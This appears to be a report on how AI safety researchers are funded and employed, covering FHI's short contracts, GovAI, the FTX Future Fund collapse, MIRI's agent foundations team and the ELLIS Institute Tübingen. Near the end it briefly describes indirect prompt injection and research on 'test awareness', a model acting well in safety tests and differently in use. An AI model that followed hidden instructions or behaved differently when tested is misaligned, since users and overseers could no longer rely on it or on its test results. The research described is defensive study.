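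The two lessons conflict for a researcher whose project takes longer than her contract. An institute that will exist in ten years doesn't help her much if she must look for another job in 18 months. She has good reason to choose work she can publish by then, which is the habit Sandberg wanted long-term funding to break.

The argument for a trial is strongest when a director can learn little from interviews and references about who will do well. Bostrom was looking for people who could work in areas with no established method, so a conventional list of publications was a poor guide. Suppose a director appoints ten such people and three turn out very well. If the posts were permanent, the other seven people would stay for decades, and the director would soon learn to appoint only safe candidates. If the posts last three years, the director can then replace those seven.

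The 30% figure comes from memory, and it doesn't separate people whom FHI turned down from people who left for a better job before their contracts ended, so it doesn't show that the other 70% failed. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the research scholars, whose posts lasted two years by design. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* announced the plans of eight scholars who were finishing one autumn. At least one was staying, as acting co-leader of the biotechnology team. FHI would not necessarily have wanted to lose the others.

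Sandberg also credits short contracts with attracting people who loved the work and putting off careerists. But they must have put off people who loved the work and had children or a mortgage, too. A 25-year-old with few commitments can accept a 30% chance of an extension much more easily than a 45-year-old who would have to leave a permanent job.

The case for a trial is also weaker for senior people because an employer has less to find out about them. Someone who has led a group for 15 years has a record the employer can read, and her former students and colleagues can describe what she is like to work for. The employer still can't know whether her next big idea will succeed, but two years is too short to find out. The biologists HHMI supported began to outperform similar scientists only after four or five years.

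A better design for senior people might be a shorter first contract followed by a much longer one for those who do well. EMBL comes closer to this, with five years followed by up to four more. FHI had no second stage. Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler all stayed until the end, by which time Sandberg had been there for 18 years, but they appear to have worked on a succession of short contracts, and none of them seems to have gained any protection from long service.

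This mattered in 2023 because the faculty could close the whole institute without dismissing anyone, by letting the contracts expire. Bostrom had used short contracts because Oxford made it so hard to dismiss anyone, and he wanted to be able to let go of recruits who had not worked out. Permanent staff would have been much harder to remove, and the faculty might have had to negotiate or find them other work. So when an institute belongs to a larger organisation, a candidate should ask who decides on renewal, because the director who hires her may not have the power to keep her.

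### GovAI leaves Oxford

One of FHI's teams survived the institute's closure because it had already become independent. The political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 he had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that the university would not let him combine that job with his Oxford post, and that GovAI's affiliation with Oxford depended on his holding both. GovAI therefore became an independent non-profit, with Dafoe as a co-leader.

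Sandberg says instead that GovAI left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions, but the two accounts are compatible. GovAI also wrote that it had already been considering a non-profit because the administrative burden would be much lower, and that most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway. Several of the people it hoped to involve still needed the university's approval to take part, so it had good reason to be tactful about the faculty. Universities differ on dual posts, as Steinhardt's two jobs at Berkeley and Transluce show, and a more flexible rule might have kept GovAI at Oxford longer.

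Independence gave GovAI control over its own hiring and, most usefully for its staff, meant that no university faculty could end their contracts in 2023. It also freed GovAI from Oxford's pay scale, which FHI had to follow however much money its donors offered. GovAI's *Research Fellow* lists typical salaries of £84,000 to £103,500 in London and $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington, and says there may be room to pay more if salary would otherwise prevent someone from accepting.

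Independence also brought a conflict of interest. On the forum where GovAI announced its plans, a reader asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies impartially. The reply was that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision, and that no single group from industry, policy or academia would hold a majority on the board. That may work for a single report that ranks companies, but it would be harder to apply to GovAI's choice of what to study.

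GovAI still depended heavily on one funder. According to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given it almost $3 million by July 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of the listed total, but its true share was probably lower, because the figures are four years old and omit at least two other donors whom GovAI has thanked. GovAI's staff didn't need a faculty's support as well as a funder's, as FHI's staff had, but losing their funder would have been very serious.

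GovAI has kept using short contracts since it left Oxford. It hires research fellows on fixed two-year contracts, which may be renewed, and offers one-year posts to less experienced researchers. Sandberg's reason for short contracts was that Oxford could hardly dismiss anyone, which no longer applied once GovAI left. GovAI doesn't explain why it kept them. It may want a trial period or be unwilling to promise salaries for longer than its grants last. It may also see the posts partly as training, since it advertises the influential jobs former staff have taken in governments and AI companies.

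During those two years, a fellow has considerable freedom to choose projects, shape a research agenda and decide how to publish, with guidance from a senior fellow or one of GovAI's leaders. She also supervises junior researchers and may help assess job candidates. The advertisement mentions no budget of her own and no power to hire, so the post is closer to a research lead than a group leader, though GovAI wants people with substantial experience. The advertisement also gives no figure for how many fellows get a second contract. Applicants who reach the later stages must write a detailed agenda for their first two years at GovAI, but a five-year project would depend on a renewal that GovAI has not promised.

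## Support that ended early: the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and MIRI in 2024

GovAI fellows know when their contracts will end, but other researchers have lost support early. In November 2022, people with grants from the FTX Future Fund, a large new charitable fund, learned within days that they would probably never receive money it had promised them. In June 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety non-profits, parted with its team of senior theorists although it was not short of money.

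### What the Future Fund promised

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. According to its launch announcement, most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

The fund's June 2022 update lists 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million of that, or roughly 15%, went to 76 grants and investments in AI. They included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit that was building a research assistant from language models, and $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators at Cornell. Smaller grants to individuals included $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research and $42,600 to Andi Peng for salary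 and computing.

The fund also made decisions unusually quickly. It gave more than 100 people their own grant budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved the grants they proposed within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through this scheme. In one case outside AI, a law student had a job offer that was about to expire. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and he chose to work on biosecurity policy instead of joining the law firm. The quick decision made it easier for him to turn down a secure job, but it left him little time to check whether the fund's money was safe.

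Bankman-Fried's other giving carried the same risk. Building a Stronger Future, a separate foundation of his, had awarded the news organisation ProPublica a grant with payments due in April 2023 and April 2024, but put both payments on hold after FTX collapsed. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would continue the work with other resources, which a person living on a single grant could not have done.

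### November 2022

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, as Fortune reported, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. They offered to answer grantees' questions in their personal capacities.

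In the discussion under the letter, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that he had warned many people about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty before FTX collapsed. He still accepted a grant, partly because he expected it to come with more freedom than other funders' money. But he encouraged Lightcone to use a different funder for a loan to buy property, because he didn't want to be tied to FTX for so long. None of the people he had talked to expected large-scale fraud. Someone applying for $40,000 would have had little chance of learning as much as he did.

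### How the bankruptcy estate recovered money

People who had already received their grants risked having to return the money. Under American bankruptcy law, the managers of a bankrupt company can try to take back payments it made in the two years before it filed, if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A charitable grant is an obvious target because the donor gets nothing in return. The Future Fund made all its grants within those two years.

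The managers could send a demand letter and negotiate a settlement, then sue if that failed. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly, writing for Open Philanthropy's in-house legal team, said the lawyers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits, an average of at most $1.4 million each, without suing anyone by the time an independent examiner reported to the court in 2024. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations weren't worth the cost of recovering, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

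The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue grant recipients. In *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, Molly explained that the deadline passed in November 2024 and that negotiating over a demand letter did not extend it. Recipients were probably safe after that unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Other countries' laws may allow longer. One grantee in New Zealand replied that he would not be completely certain he was safe until six years had passed, though he doubted anyone would hire lawyers there over a small grant.

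During those two years, a non-profit holding FTX money had a shorter runway than its bank balance suggested. If it spent the money on salaries, it might later have to repay the same amount from other funds, but setting the money aside meant finding other funding immediately, while many other grantees were also looking.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to align AI with human interests, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation and had not spent most of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it intended to return the full amount once it was clear how to do so responsibly. ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because other supporters were happy to replace the money. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year general support grant to ARC, also of $1.25 million,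 though the matching sum may be a coincidence.

Lightcone was in a much worse position. It had received around $4 million from FTX and by the collapse had spent almost all of it on the programmes the money was for. Lightcone says it offered the estate a large share of its assets and cash, and that the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and then sued. In October 2023 the estate also told the court that it wanted information about payments totalling $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

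The largest settlement in this circle came from Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects and passed some FTX money on to others. It paid the estate an amount equal to the FTX funds it had received. According to a reader's summary of the settlement papers under *Habryka's Quick takes*, suing many of the smaller recipients that received FTX money through Effective Ventures would have been uneconomical. Those recipients may also have had extra legal defences because the money reached them indirectly. A small group could therefore be safer if its grant came through another charity, though nobody had planned this.

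### The emergency money

Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. They could apply if they had not received all their money, or if they had received it and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might be rejected. Staff would consider the benefits of stability, but expected to hold every project to a higher standard than before because the field now had less money. They aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner if an applicant had an urgent deadline.

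The collapse also affected organisations that had received no money from FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most of its grantmaking on AI risk and other long-term concerns while it worked out its new standard. It kept its existing commitments and made exceptions for urgent cases and for core grantees who would otherwise face serious disruption. But a non-profit awaiting a decision on a new grant might have waited longer and received less.

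Someone asked Open Philanthropy to insure grantees against recovery claims, but its staff replied that they did not expect to. A commenter pointed out that insurance can make a lawsuit more likely, since a creditor who would not sue a graduate student with no money may well sue one whose insurer can pay.

Other funders offered smaller sums. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubled its budgets for rapid grants. A comment under *SFF is doubling speculation (rapid) grant budgets* suggests that much of this was money from the next grant round, paid early. Nonlinear, a small effective altruism organisation, offered grants under $10,000. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended a total of $753,162 in "career transition" grants for individuals who had to change their plans. This total excludes its grants to affected organisations, which it recorded separately.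 The name "career transition" suggests that some of these individuals were moving to other work.

### Eleven years of agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI had savings to support its researchers. The institute had operated on donations since 2000, and a MIRI employee described Open Philanthropy as by far its largest funder ever. After major gifts in 2020 and 2021, it did not need to ask for more. According to MIRI (2024), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, held no formal fundraiser after 2019, and expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It generally tried to keep at least two years of costs in reserve, and invested most of this in a broad range of stocks and bonds.

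Among other things, this paid for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an intelligent agent should reason, including about itself. Abram Demski, a member of the team, worked on what MIRI calls tiling, the study of when an AI system that rewrites its own code or builds a successor will pass on its safety properties to the new version. The successor may be more intelligent than the system that builds it, so the builder cannot predict what it will do and has to trust it on general principles. Few companies would pay for work so far from a product, and it could take many years to produce a useful theorem.

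MIRI made this its main focus in 2013 and kept a team on it until 2024, two years longer than EMBL lets a group leader stay. No published rule limited how long the researchers could remain. But the team's position depended on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, a senior leader there. They had set up the team and, in MIRI's word, "sponsored" it.

### The change of strategy

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its new chief executive Malo Bourgon, set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication, and research. Bourgon wrote that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding in time and somewhat more hopeful about governments. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general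 intelligence within nine years.

Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards.

A theorist who read the update in January 2024 could have found reasons both to stay and to leave. In it, MIRI promised to continue its alignment research programmes and expand the research team, but also disclosed that it had made no effort to enlarge the agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022. Bourgon's history of MIRI describes about six changes of main focus in 23 years, and he wrote that MIRI should "just ditch" any strategy that turned out to be wrong. Agent foundations had survived a turn to engineering in 2017 and another reassessment in 2020, which may have made it look safer than it was.

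MIRI repeated in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it was still supporting various technical research programmes. On 14 June, it announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that this kind of research would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI (2024) considered but rejected both giving the team a different focus and offering it fiscal sponsorship, in which the team would have raised its own money and run itself while MIRI handled the legal and financial administration.

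Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications staff, wrote in the discussion of the June newsletter that MIRI's leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed. A reader asked why, if MIRI wanted governments to pause AI so that people had time to solve the problem, it wouldn't at least host researchers who were trying to solve it. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, so its doubts were about this particular programme.

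### Where the theorists went

The public announcement came 16 days before the team left, but its members had known for much longer that their jobs were in question. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that the decision process had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant applications and a job search had then taken more. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay monthly, and continued his work on tiling. Neither his post nor MIRI's announcement mentions severance pay or other transitional support, but it may have existed, since people often keep such arrangements private.

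Demski also wanted to work more openly. He felt burned out by MIRI's secrecy and thought secret research went more slowly because it got less feedback. Secrecy is also a disadvantage for anyone who might lose a job, because a future employer cannot read unpublished work.

One outsider had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, but changed his mind after talking to its members. He decided that they would do better in their own organisation, where they could raise money, control their budget and choose their agenda, than under leaders who had lost hope in the subject. He spent some weeks trying to arrange this, which led to AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several former MIRI researchers, but won only relatively small amounts. The researchers mostly went back to applying separately. The argument for independence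 was reasonable, but a team going independent needs to raise money before its members lose their salaries.

Some theoretical work seems to have continued at MIRI. A staff member wrote in December 2024 that MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before. A 2026 copy of MIRI's team page lists Sam Eisenstat under research, though he may not have belonged to the team that left.

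### Why reserves did not save the team

A non-profit with two years of reserves from other funders would have survived the Future Fund's collapse. MIRI's reserves did not help its theorists, because its leaders decided how to spend them. If anything, the reserves made it easier for MIRI to change direction, since it could hire communications staff before finding out whether its old donors liked the new plan. MIRI admitted that it did not know how many of the donors to its alignment research would support the new work.

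General support lets a director close a group that the donors admired. A gift restricted to agent foundations would have been harder to redirect, although MIRI could still have declined to host the team.

A rich company offers no more protection against a change of plan. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years, and disbanded it in 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

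### Terms that would have helped

A contract cannot stop a funder from failing or a director from changing her mind, but it can decide who bears the cost.

| Term | If the funder collapses | If the employer changes strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Long notice | Helps only if the employer has money from other sources | Gives the researcher a salary while she looks for a new post |
| Severance pay | Helps if the cash is already in a separate account | Replaces her salary for a time, but does not pay her staff |
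| Portable budget | Covers only money that the funder has already paid | Lets the group move, if another organisation will take it |
| Guaranteed wind-down | Needs cash that the employer set aside in advance | Keeps the group together while it finishes work and applies for grants |

For people on Future Fund grants, the most useful protection would have been cash from a second donor, held in an account reserved for that purpose. Paying a three-year grant in full on the first day also helps, because the organisation no longer depends on later instalments. This could not fully protect FTX's grantees, since the bankruptcy estate could claim money they had already received. But bankruptcies of that kind are rare, and a missed instalment is a more common danger, particularly for the many groups that now depend on one large funder.

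MIRI's theorists would have gained most from a guaranteed wind-down period and a budget they could take with them. Fiscal sponsorship would have come close if MIRI had also given the team a year's budget. A year's budget for Varga's hypothetical group is $900,000, less than 6% of the reserves MIRI expected to hold at the end of 2024. With a year's money, the team could have applied for grants as a group with a payroll and a plan, rather than as unemployed individuals.

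MIRI could reply that its donors gave money to prevent a catastrophe, not to protect jobs, and that paying for a year of research it no longer believes in would leave less money for better work. This is a serious objection from people who think they have very little time. It is weaker if the employer promises that year of funding at the start, to help persuade someone to give up a permanent post, and budgets for it then.

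The clearest published examples of such terms come from biology: HHMI's phase-out, Janelia's transition funding and the long notice in EMBL's few indefinite appointments. Non-profits seldom publish their employment contracts, so a candidate for an AI safety post will usually have to ask for these terms and get them in writing. She should also ask what she would have to sign when she leaves. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had threatened to take away equity that departing staff had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. OpenAI later told former employees it would not enforce those agreements.

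## The ELLIS Institute Tübingen: six-year posts backed by a private gift

A few AI researchers hold posts much like those of biologists at EMBL. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, in south-west Germany, appoints group leaders for six years, pays for staff and equipment, and requires no teaching. It opened in July 2023 as a gGmbH, a German non-profit company. Its main backer, the foundation of Hans-Werner Hector, who co-founded the software company SAP, promised it €100 million.

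The institute is the first of several that ELLIS, the European network of AI researchers, hopes to see across the continent. At the launch, Baden-Württemberg's state science minister predicted that it would be able to compete with large companies' research departments, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Europe's first ELLIS Institute is launched in Tübingen*. The institute's scientific director, Bernhard Schölkopf, is also a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, part of Germany's publicly funded Max Planck Society. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen listed 13 research groups in September 2026. Three work mainly on AI safety, and the others study subjects such as machine vision and AI for science.

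### An endowment or ten years of money

The funding announcements indicate that the €100 million gift is a spend-down fund, although the institute's job advertisements call it an "endowment". ELLIS (2020) reported that the foundation agreed in December 2020 to provide up to €100 million over ten years. Hector and the head of the state government signed the funding agreement in January 2022, for a total of €100 million "over the next ten years", according to *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* by Cyber Valley, a publicly backed AI research campus in Stuttgart and Tübingen. The institute's own report of the opening, *Jump start success*, gives the same period.

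Spent over ten years, the gift provides €10 million a year, not counting interest. If it were an endowment, the institute might spend 4% of it a year, or €4 million, and rely on investment returns to cover both the spending and inflation.

The institute has not published a cost per group, which is needed to estimate how many groups these budgets could fund. It planned to recruit up to 15 group leaders, according to Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*. Dividing €10 million by 15 gives about €670,000 a year per group.

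That figure is plausible for a small core group. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, also in Tübingen, pays for a leader, a postdoc, one or two doctoral students, a technician and secretarial help, according to its *Max Planck Research Group Leaders (f/m/d)*. If five such posts cost an average of €90,000 each (a rough guess), salaries come to €450,000, leaving about €220,000 for equipment, computing and the group's share of the institute's running costs. A group that trains large models could easily need more, so the table also shows a cost of €1 million.

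| | Endowment, spending 4% a year | Spend-down fund over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | €4 million | €10 million |
| Groups at €670,000 a year | About 6 | About 15 |
| Groups at €1 million a year | 4 | 10 |
| Total spent after 10 years | €40 million | €100 million |
| Total spent after 25 years | €100 million | €100 million |
| Total spent after 40 years | €160 million | €100 million |

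If the Hector gift were an endowment, it would take 25 years to pay for as much research as it now pays for in ten, and it could support only six group leaders at a time. Keeping 15 groups going indefinitely would have required a gift of about €250 million. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI safety to come within a decade has good reason to prefer the spend-down fund, because research that arrives in 2045 may be too late to matter. An endowment would be better for a group leader who hopes to stay until retirement, if she held one of the six posts.

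These sums are simplified. If the institute had received all the money on the first day and earned 4% on the balance, it could have spent about €12.3 million a year for ten years. But the announcements give no payment schedule, so the foundation may be paying in instalments and keeping the interest. The state also promised €25 million, a building and administration. If the institute spends the €25 million over the same ten years, it could fund three or four more groups at €670,000 a year each, or give 15 groups about €830,000 a year each.

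### When the money runs out

A ten-year fund can pay for a full six-year post only if the holder starts within the first four years. The announcements don't make clear when the ten years began, so they could end in January 2032, counting from the signing in January 2022, or in the middle of 2033, counting from the institute's opening.

This makes no difference to the first recruits, because a six-year post that started in autumn 2023 ends in autumn 2029. It could matter to the newest ones, because the institute planned to make its latest appointments in April 2026, and a six-year post starting that autumn would last until autumn 2032. If the earlier end date for the gift is right, the money would stop several months before the post ends.

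The institute's slow start probably helps. It had four new group leaders in autumn 2023, and at €670,000 each they would have cost less than €3 million in their first year. If the foundation lets the institute carry unspent money forward, the gift will last beyond its nominal end. The foundation could also give more, and the institute has several years to find other donors. Still, supporting 15 groups for another six years at the same cost would take about €60 million, and most of them would need the money at about the same time.

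A candidate should therefore ask whether the institute has set aside the money for her whole contract. The Hector Foundation is a much more conventional donor than the FTX Future Fund and signed its agreement in public, so a sudden failure seems unlikely. The more likely problem is that the money runs out on schedule and nobody has arranged a replacement.

### The post as advertised

The latest call for group leaders, *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* (2025), offers posts for six years "initially", with "full academic freedom", no teaching and minimal committee and other administrative work. The institute promises generous funding for staff, equipment and running costs, and describes its packages as globally competitive, but the call doesn't specify the salary, budget or number of staff. Candidates need a doctorate and may work in any area of machine learning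 or AI.

As written, the call offers more freedom than Janelia does, since it sets no broad subject, no limit on group size and no ban on outside grants. A group leader could move from studying deception in language models to designing ways to supervise them without first asking whether the institute still supported work in her field. If Varga, the invented professor, took such a post, she would keep at least part of her team for six years even if every outside funder turned her down. The budget she negotiated would determine how much of the team she could keep.

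What happens after six years is much less clear. The word "initially" implies that the institute can extend a post, but the call doesn't specify who decides, what standard they apply or how long a leader can stay in total. It also doesn't mention a phase-out for leaders whose posts aren't renewed.

The nearest published rule is that of a partner, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where a Max Planck Research Group runs for six years and its leader's contract can be extended once, by three years, after a positive evaluation. *Max Planck Research Group Leader at the MPI for Intelligent Systems* adds that the extension also depends on available funding and labour law. This rule governs Max Planck's own groups, and there is no sign that the ELLIS Institute has adopted it. If it did, its group leaders could stay for nine years, as at EMBL.

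Instead of an extension, a group leader might get a permanent post with one of the public partners. The 2025 call mentions a tenure-track option at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and possible co-appointment there or, "for outstanding senior candidates", as a professor at the University of Tübingen. Cyber Valley's *Principal Investigators (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*, the call that closed in December 2024, offered possible co-appointment as a full professor without reserving it for senior candidates, and stated only that "a tenure track option exists". The new wording may just clarify what the institute always meant, but a junior applicant can now expect less from the university.

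The institute has made joint appointments with the university. Tübingen AI Center lists Rediet Abebe, who leads the group on AI and mechanisms, as a professor at both. Jakob Macke was already a professor at Tübingen when he joined the institute, which reported that its managing director called keeping him in the town "a significant achievement". A university can evidently use a second post at the institute to persuade a professor it fears losing to stay.

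There seems to be no public example of anyone gaining a permanent post through the tenure-track option, but the first group leaders have been there for only three years, so a tenure review might not be due yet. The option is also hard to value because it has no published criteria. A candidate would want to know whether she is on the tenure track from her first day or must apply for it later, and whether the Max Planck institute will have a vacancy and the money to fund it if she passes the review.

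### Three safety groups

Jonas Geiping was the first of the three safety group leaders to join the institute, on 15 October 2023, after a postdoc in computer science at the University of Maryland. His background is in mathematical optimisation, the study of finding the best solution to a problem, which is also the mathematics behind training AI models. His group studies whether technical methods can make machine learning safe and secure, and how to make models more efficient.

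Maksym Andriushchenko came from a postdoc at EPFL, a Swiss technical university where he had finished his doctorate in 2024. He had already worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, so he probably had other options. Since September 2025 he has led a group on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The group tries to make agents act as their users intend and develops tests of what agents can do.

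Sahar Abdelnabi joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in October 2025 from Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, where she was an AI security researcher. According to the institute, one of her papers was the first to identify indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. Her group works on agents that are secure, that people can understand and steer, and that cooperate safely with other agents.

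The institute did not explain in its announcements why they came. Abdelnabi's move is the most relevant to whether such posts can compete with industry, but she may have cared less about six guaranteed years than about having her own group, choosing her subject more freely, or returning to Germany, where she did her master's degree and doctorate.

Two of the three had been postdocs and one a company researcher, so the post was a promotion to a more independent job. A tenured professor would risk much more by taking it, unless she also became a professor at Tübingen or took leave from her old post.

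### Core funding and outside grants

All three groups have outside money, although the institute promises to fund them itself. In January 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded Andriushchenko $1 million, according to *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). The institute did not state how long the grant would last. The grant would pay for Varga's hypothetical group for just over 13 months.

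The three leaders also share a two-year grant from the Alignment Project, the British government's research fund, which fully supports five researchers. They are studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in a safety test and differently in use, so a good test result would be little evidence that it is safe. *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* sets out plans to measure test awareness, find signs of it in a model's internal computations, and train models that have it for others to experiment on. The team also plans to develop ways to counteract it and to publish its data and methods openly.

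Sharing the grant let the three groups take on a larger project than one new group could easily manage. But the five researchers have less job security than their group leaders. If the grant started in early 2026, it will end in early 2028, when Geiping will have more than a year and a half left on his contract and the other two leaders will have more than three years. The leaders would then have to pay the five from core funding, win another grant or let them go.

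This is close to EMBL's mix of core funding and outside grants. The comparison is imprecise because ELLIS has not published headcounts or core budgets for the three groups. The institute describes Geiping's team as large, which suggests either that he has added outside money to a small core budget or that the core budget is generous.

### Recruitment and retention

The institute had 13 groups by September 2026, close to its target of up to 15. It has been less successful at bringing people to the region, one of the state's reasons for supporting it. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Wieland Brendel, two of the first four group leaders, moved from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and Macke was already at the university. The leaders of the safety groups, however, came from the United States, Switzerland and England.

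Three of the institute's 13 groups work on AI safety, a sizeable share for an institute with no special mission in the field. Its calls are open to all areas of machine learning, and nobody has promised to replace a safety group that leaves. This breadth also gives current group leaders some protection, since the institute has no single agenda from which safety could be dropped, as agent foundations was at MIRI.

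It is too early to judge retention. All four leaders who arrived in 2023 were still on the institute's list of groups in August 2026, but they were only halfway through their contracts. People rarely leave a well-funded post in the third year unless something has gone wrong or they get a much better offer.

Some leaders have started companies without giving up their groups. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen reported in July 2026 that Ontic Labs, which Brendel co-founded, had won €3 million from the German innovation agency SPRIND. The institute also says that Andriushchenko has co-founded Exponential Security Labs. This is by design, as the institute advertises a "fluid relationship with startups". The arrangement may help to keep people who would otherwise leave for industry, but a start-up can also take up more and more of a leader's attention, and if it succeeds it gives him somewhere to go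 when his contract ends. A safety researcher with a stake in a security company may also have a financial interest in which problems seem urgent. That would need managing, as GovAI's connection with DeepMind did.

The four leaders' first terms will end between late August and mid-October 2029 if each runs for exactly six years, so the institute will have to decide about all of them at roughly the same time. If the Max Planck institute has only one tenured post to offer, close colleagues may become competitors, as Janelia's scientists did when they needed transfer tickets. The leaders will need to know the decision well before 2029, because a doctoral student who starts this autumn and takes four years will finish in 2030.

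A second six-year term from autumn 2029 would last until autumn 2035, at least two years after the ten-year Hector gift runs out. The gift would cover a three-year extension, to autumn 2032, only if its ten years began when the institute opened or if the institute has savings. Even if the institute is pleased with all four leaders, it may therefore be unable to promise them another full term from its existing funds.

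### The gift and the public partners

Tübingen's long-term security comes mostly from the state, which is one objection to treating it as a success for private philanthropy. By the time the institute opened, Baden-Württemberg had put more than €370 million into Cyber Valley, according to idw, a German science news service. The university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems jointly run the Tübingen AI Center, which has permanent government funding. Almost all the ELLIS group leaders are affiliated with the center or the Max Planck institute, and every published route to a permanent post is through these public bodies.

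The university can also offer a senior researcher better terms than the private institute can. The Tübingen AI Center is recruiting two tenured full professors of machine learning, according to ELLIS's *Two Full Professorships (W3) of Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems* (2026). The posts come with "generous, permanent core funding" for staff such as doctoral students and postdocs, and much less teaching than usual. Either post would guarantee Varga a core group as well as her salary, though she would still have to negotiate the group's size.

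But there are only two of them, and they are open to all of machine learning. The gift let the institute advertise up to six group-leader posts in its first call, in 2023, and keep recruiting in 2024 and 2025. It also paid for posts suited to people like Geiping and Andriushchenko, who had never held a professorship and might have had little chance of getting a full one. Without the gift, the public partners might have hired one or two of the three safety researchers, but probably not all three within two years.

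The three safety leaders are also "Independent Research Group Leaders" at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, but this affiliation gives them limited protection. Nothing in the announcements obliges Max Planck to pay them if the Hector money stops, so they might lose their salaries but keep an office and access to shared equipment. If the public partners withdrew instead, the gift could still pay the leaders until their terms ended, but they would lose their best chance of a permanent job nearby. The objection therefore applies mostly to the period after the first six years.

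ELLIS Institute Finland involves the permanent employer from the start. Its group leaders are tenure-track faculty at a participating university, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *ELLIS Institute Finland opens second call for principal investigators*. They also get considerable funding for staff and equipment. A group leader in Finland knows which university will review her for a permanent post, while her counterpart in Tübingen has an option at an institute that may not be her main employer. However, the researcher in Finland probably has to take on more of the ordinary duties of a university job.

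## FAR.AI and Redwood Research: team leaders on philanthropic grants

FAR.AI and Redwood Research are non-profits that pay senior researchers from philanthropic grants, typically for two or three years at a time. Neither has a ten-year gift like the one in Tübingen. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both.

### The research lead post at FAR.AI

FAR.AI has grown to more than 40 staff since it opened in July 2022. It tests new models for companies such as OpenAI, runs evaluations for governments and organises conferences for the field. Its own researchers work in small teams called pods.

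FAR.AI's job advertisement *Research Lead* offers $170,000 to $270,000 a year to someone who will set a pod's research direction, build the team, and still write code and run experiments. FAR.AI particularly wants leads in five areas, including ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors, but candidates can also propose their own agenda. Those with a strong record can start without a finished plan and spend their first months turning a research area into an agenda.

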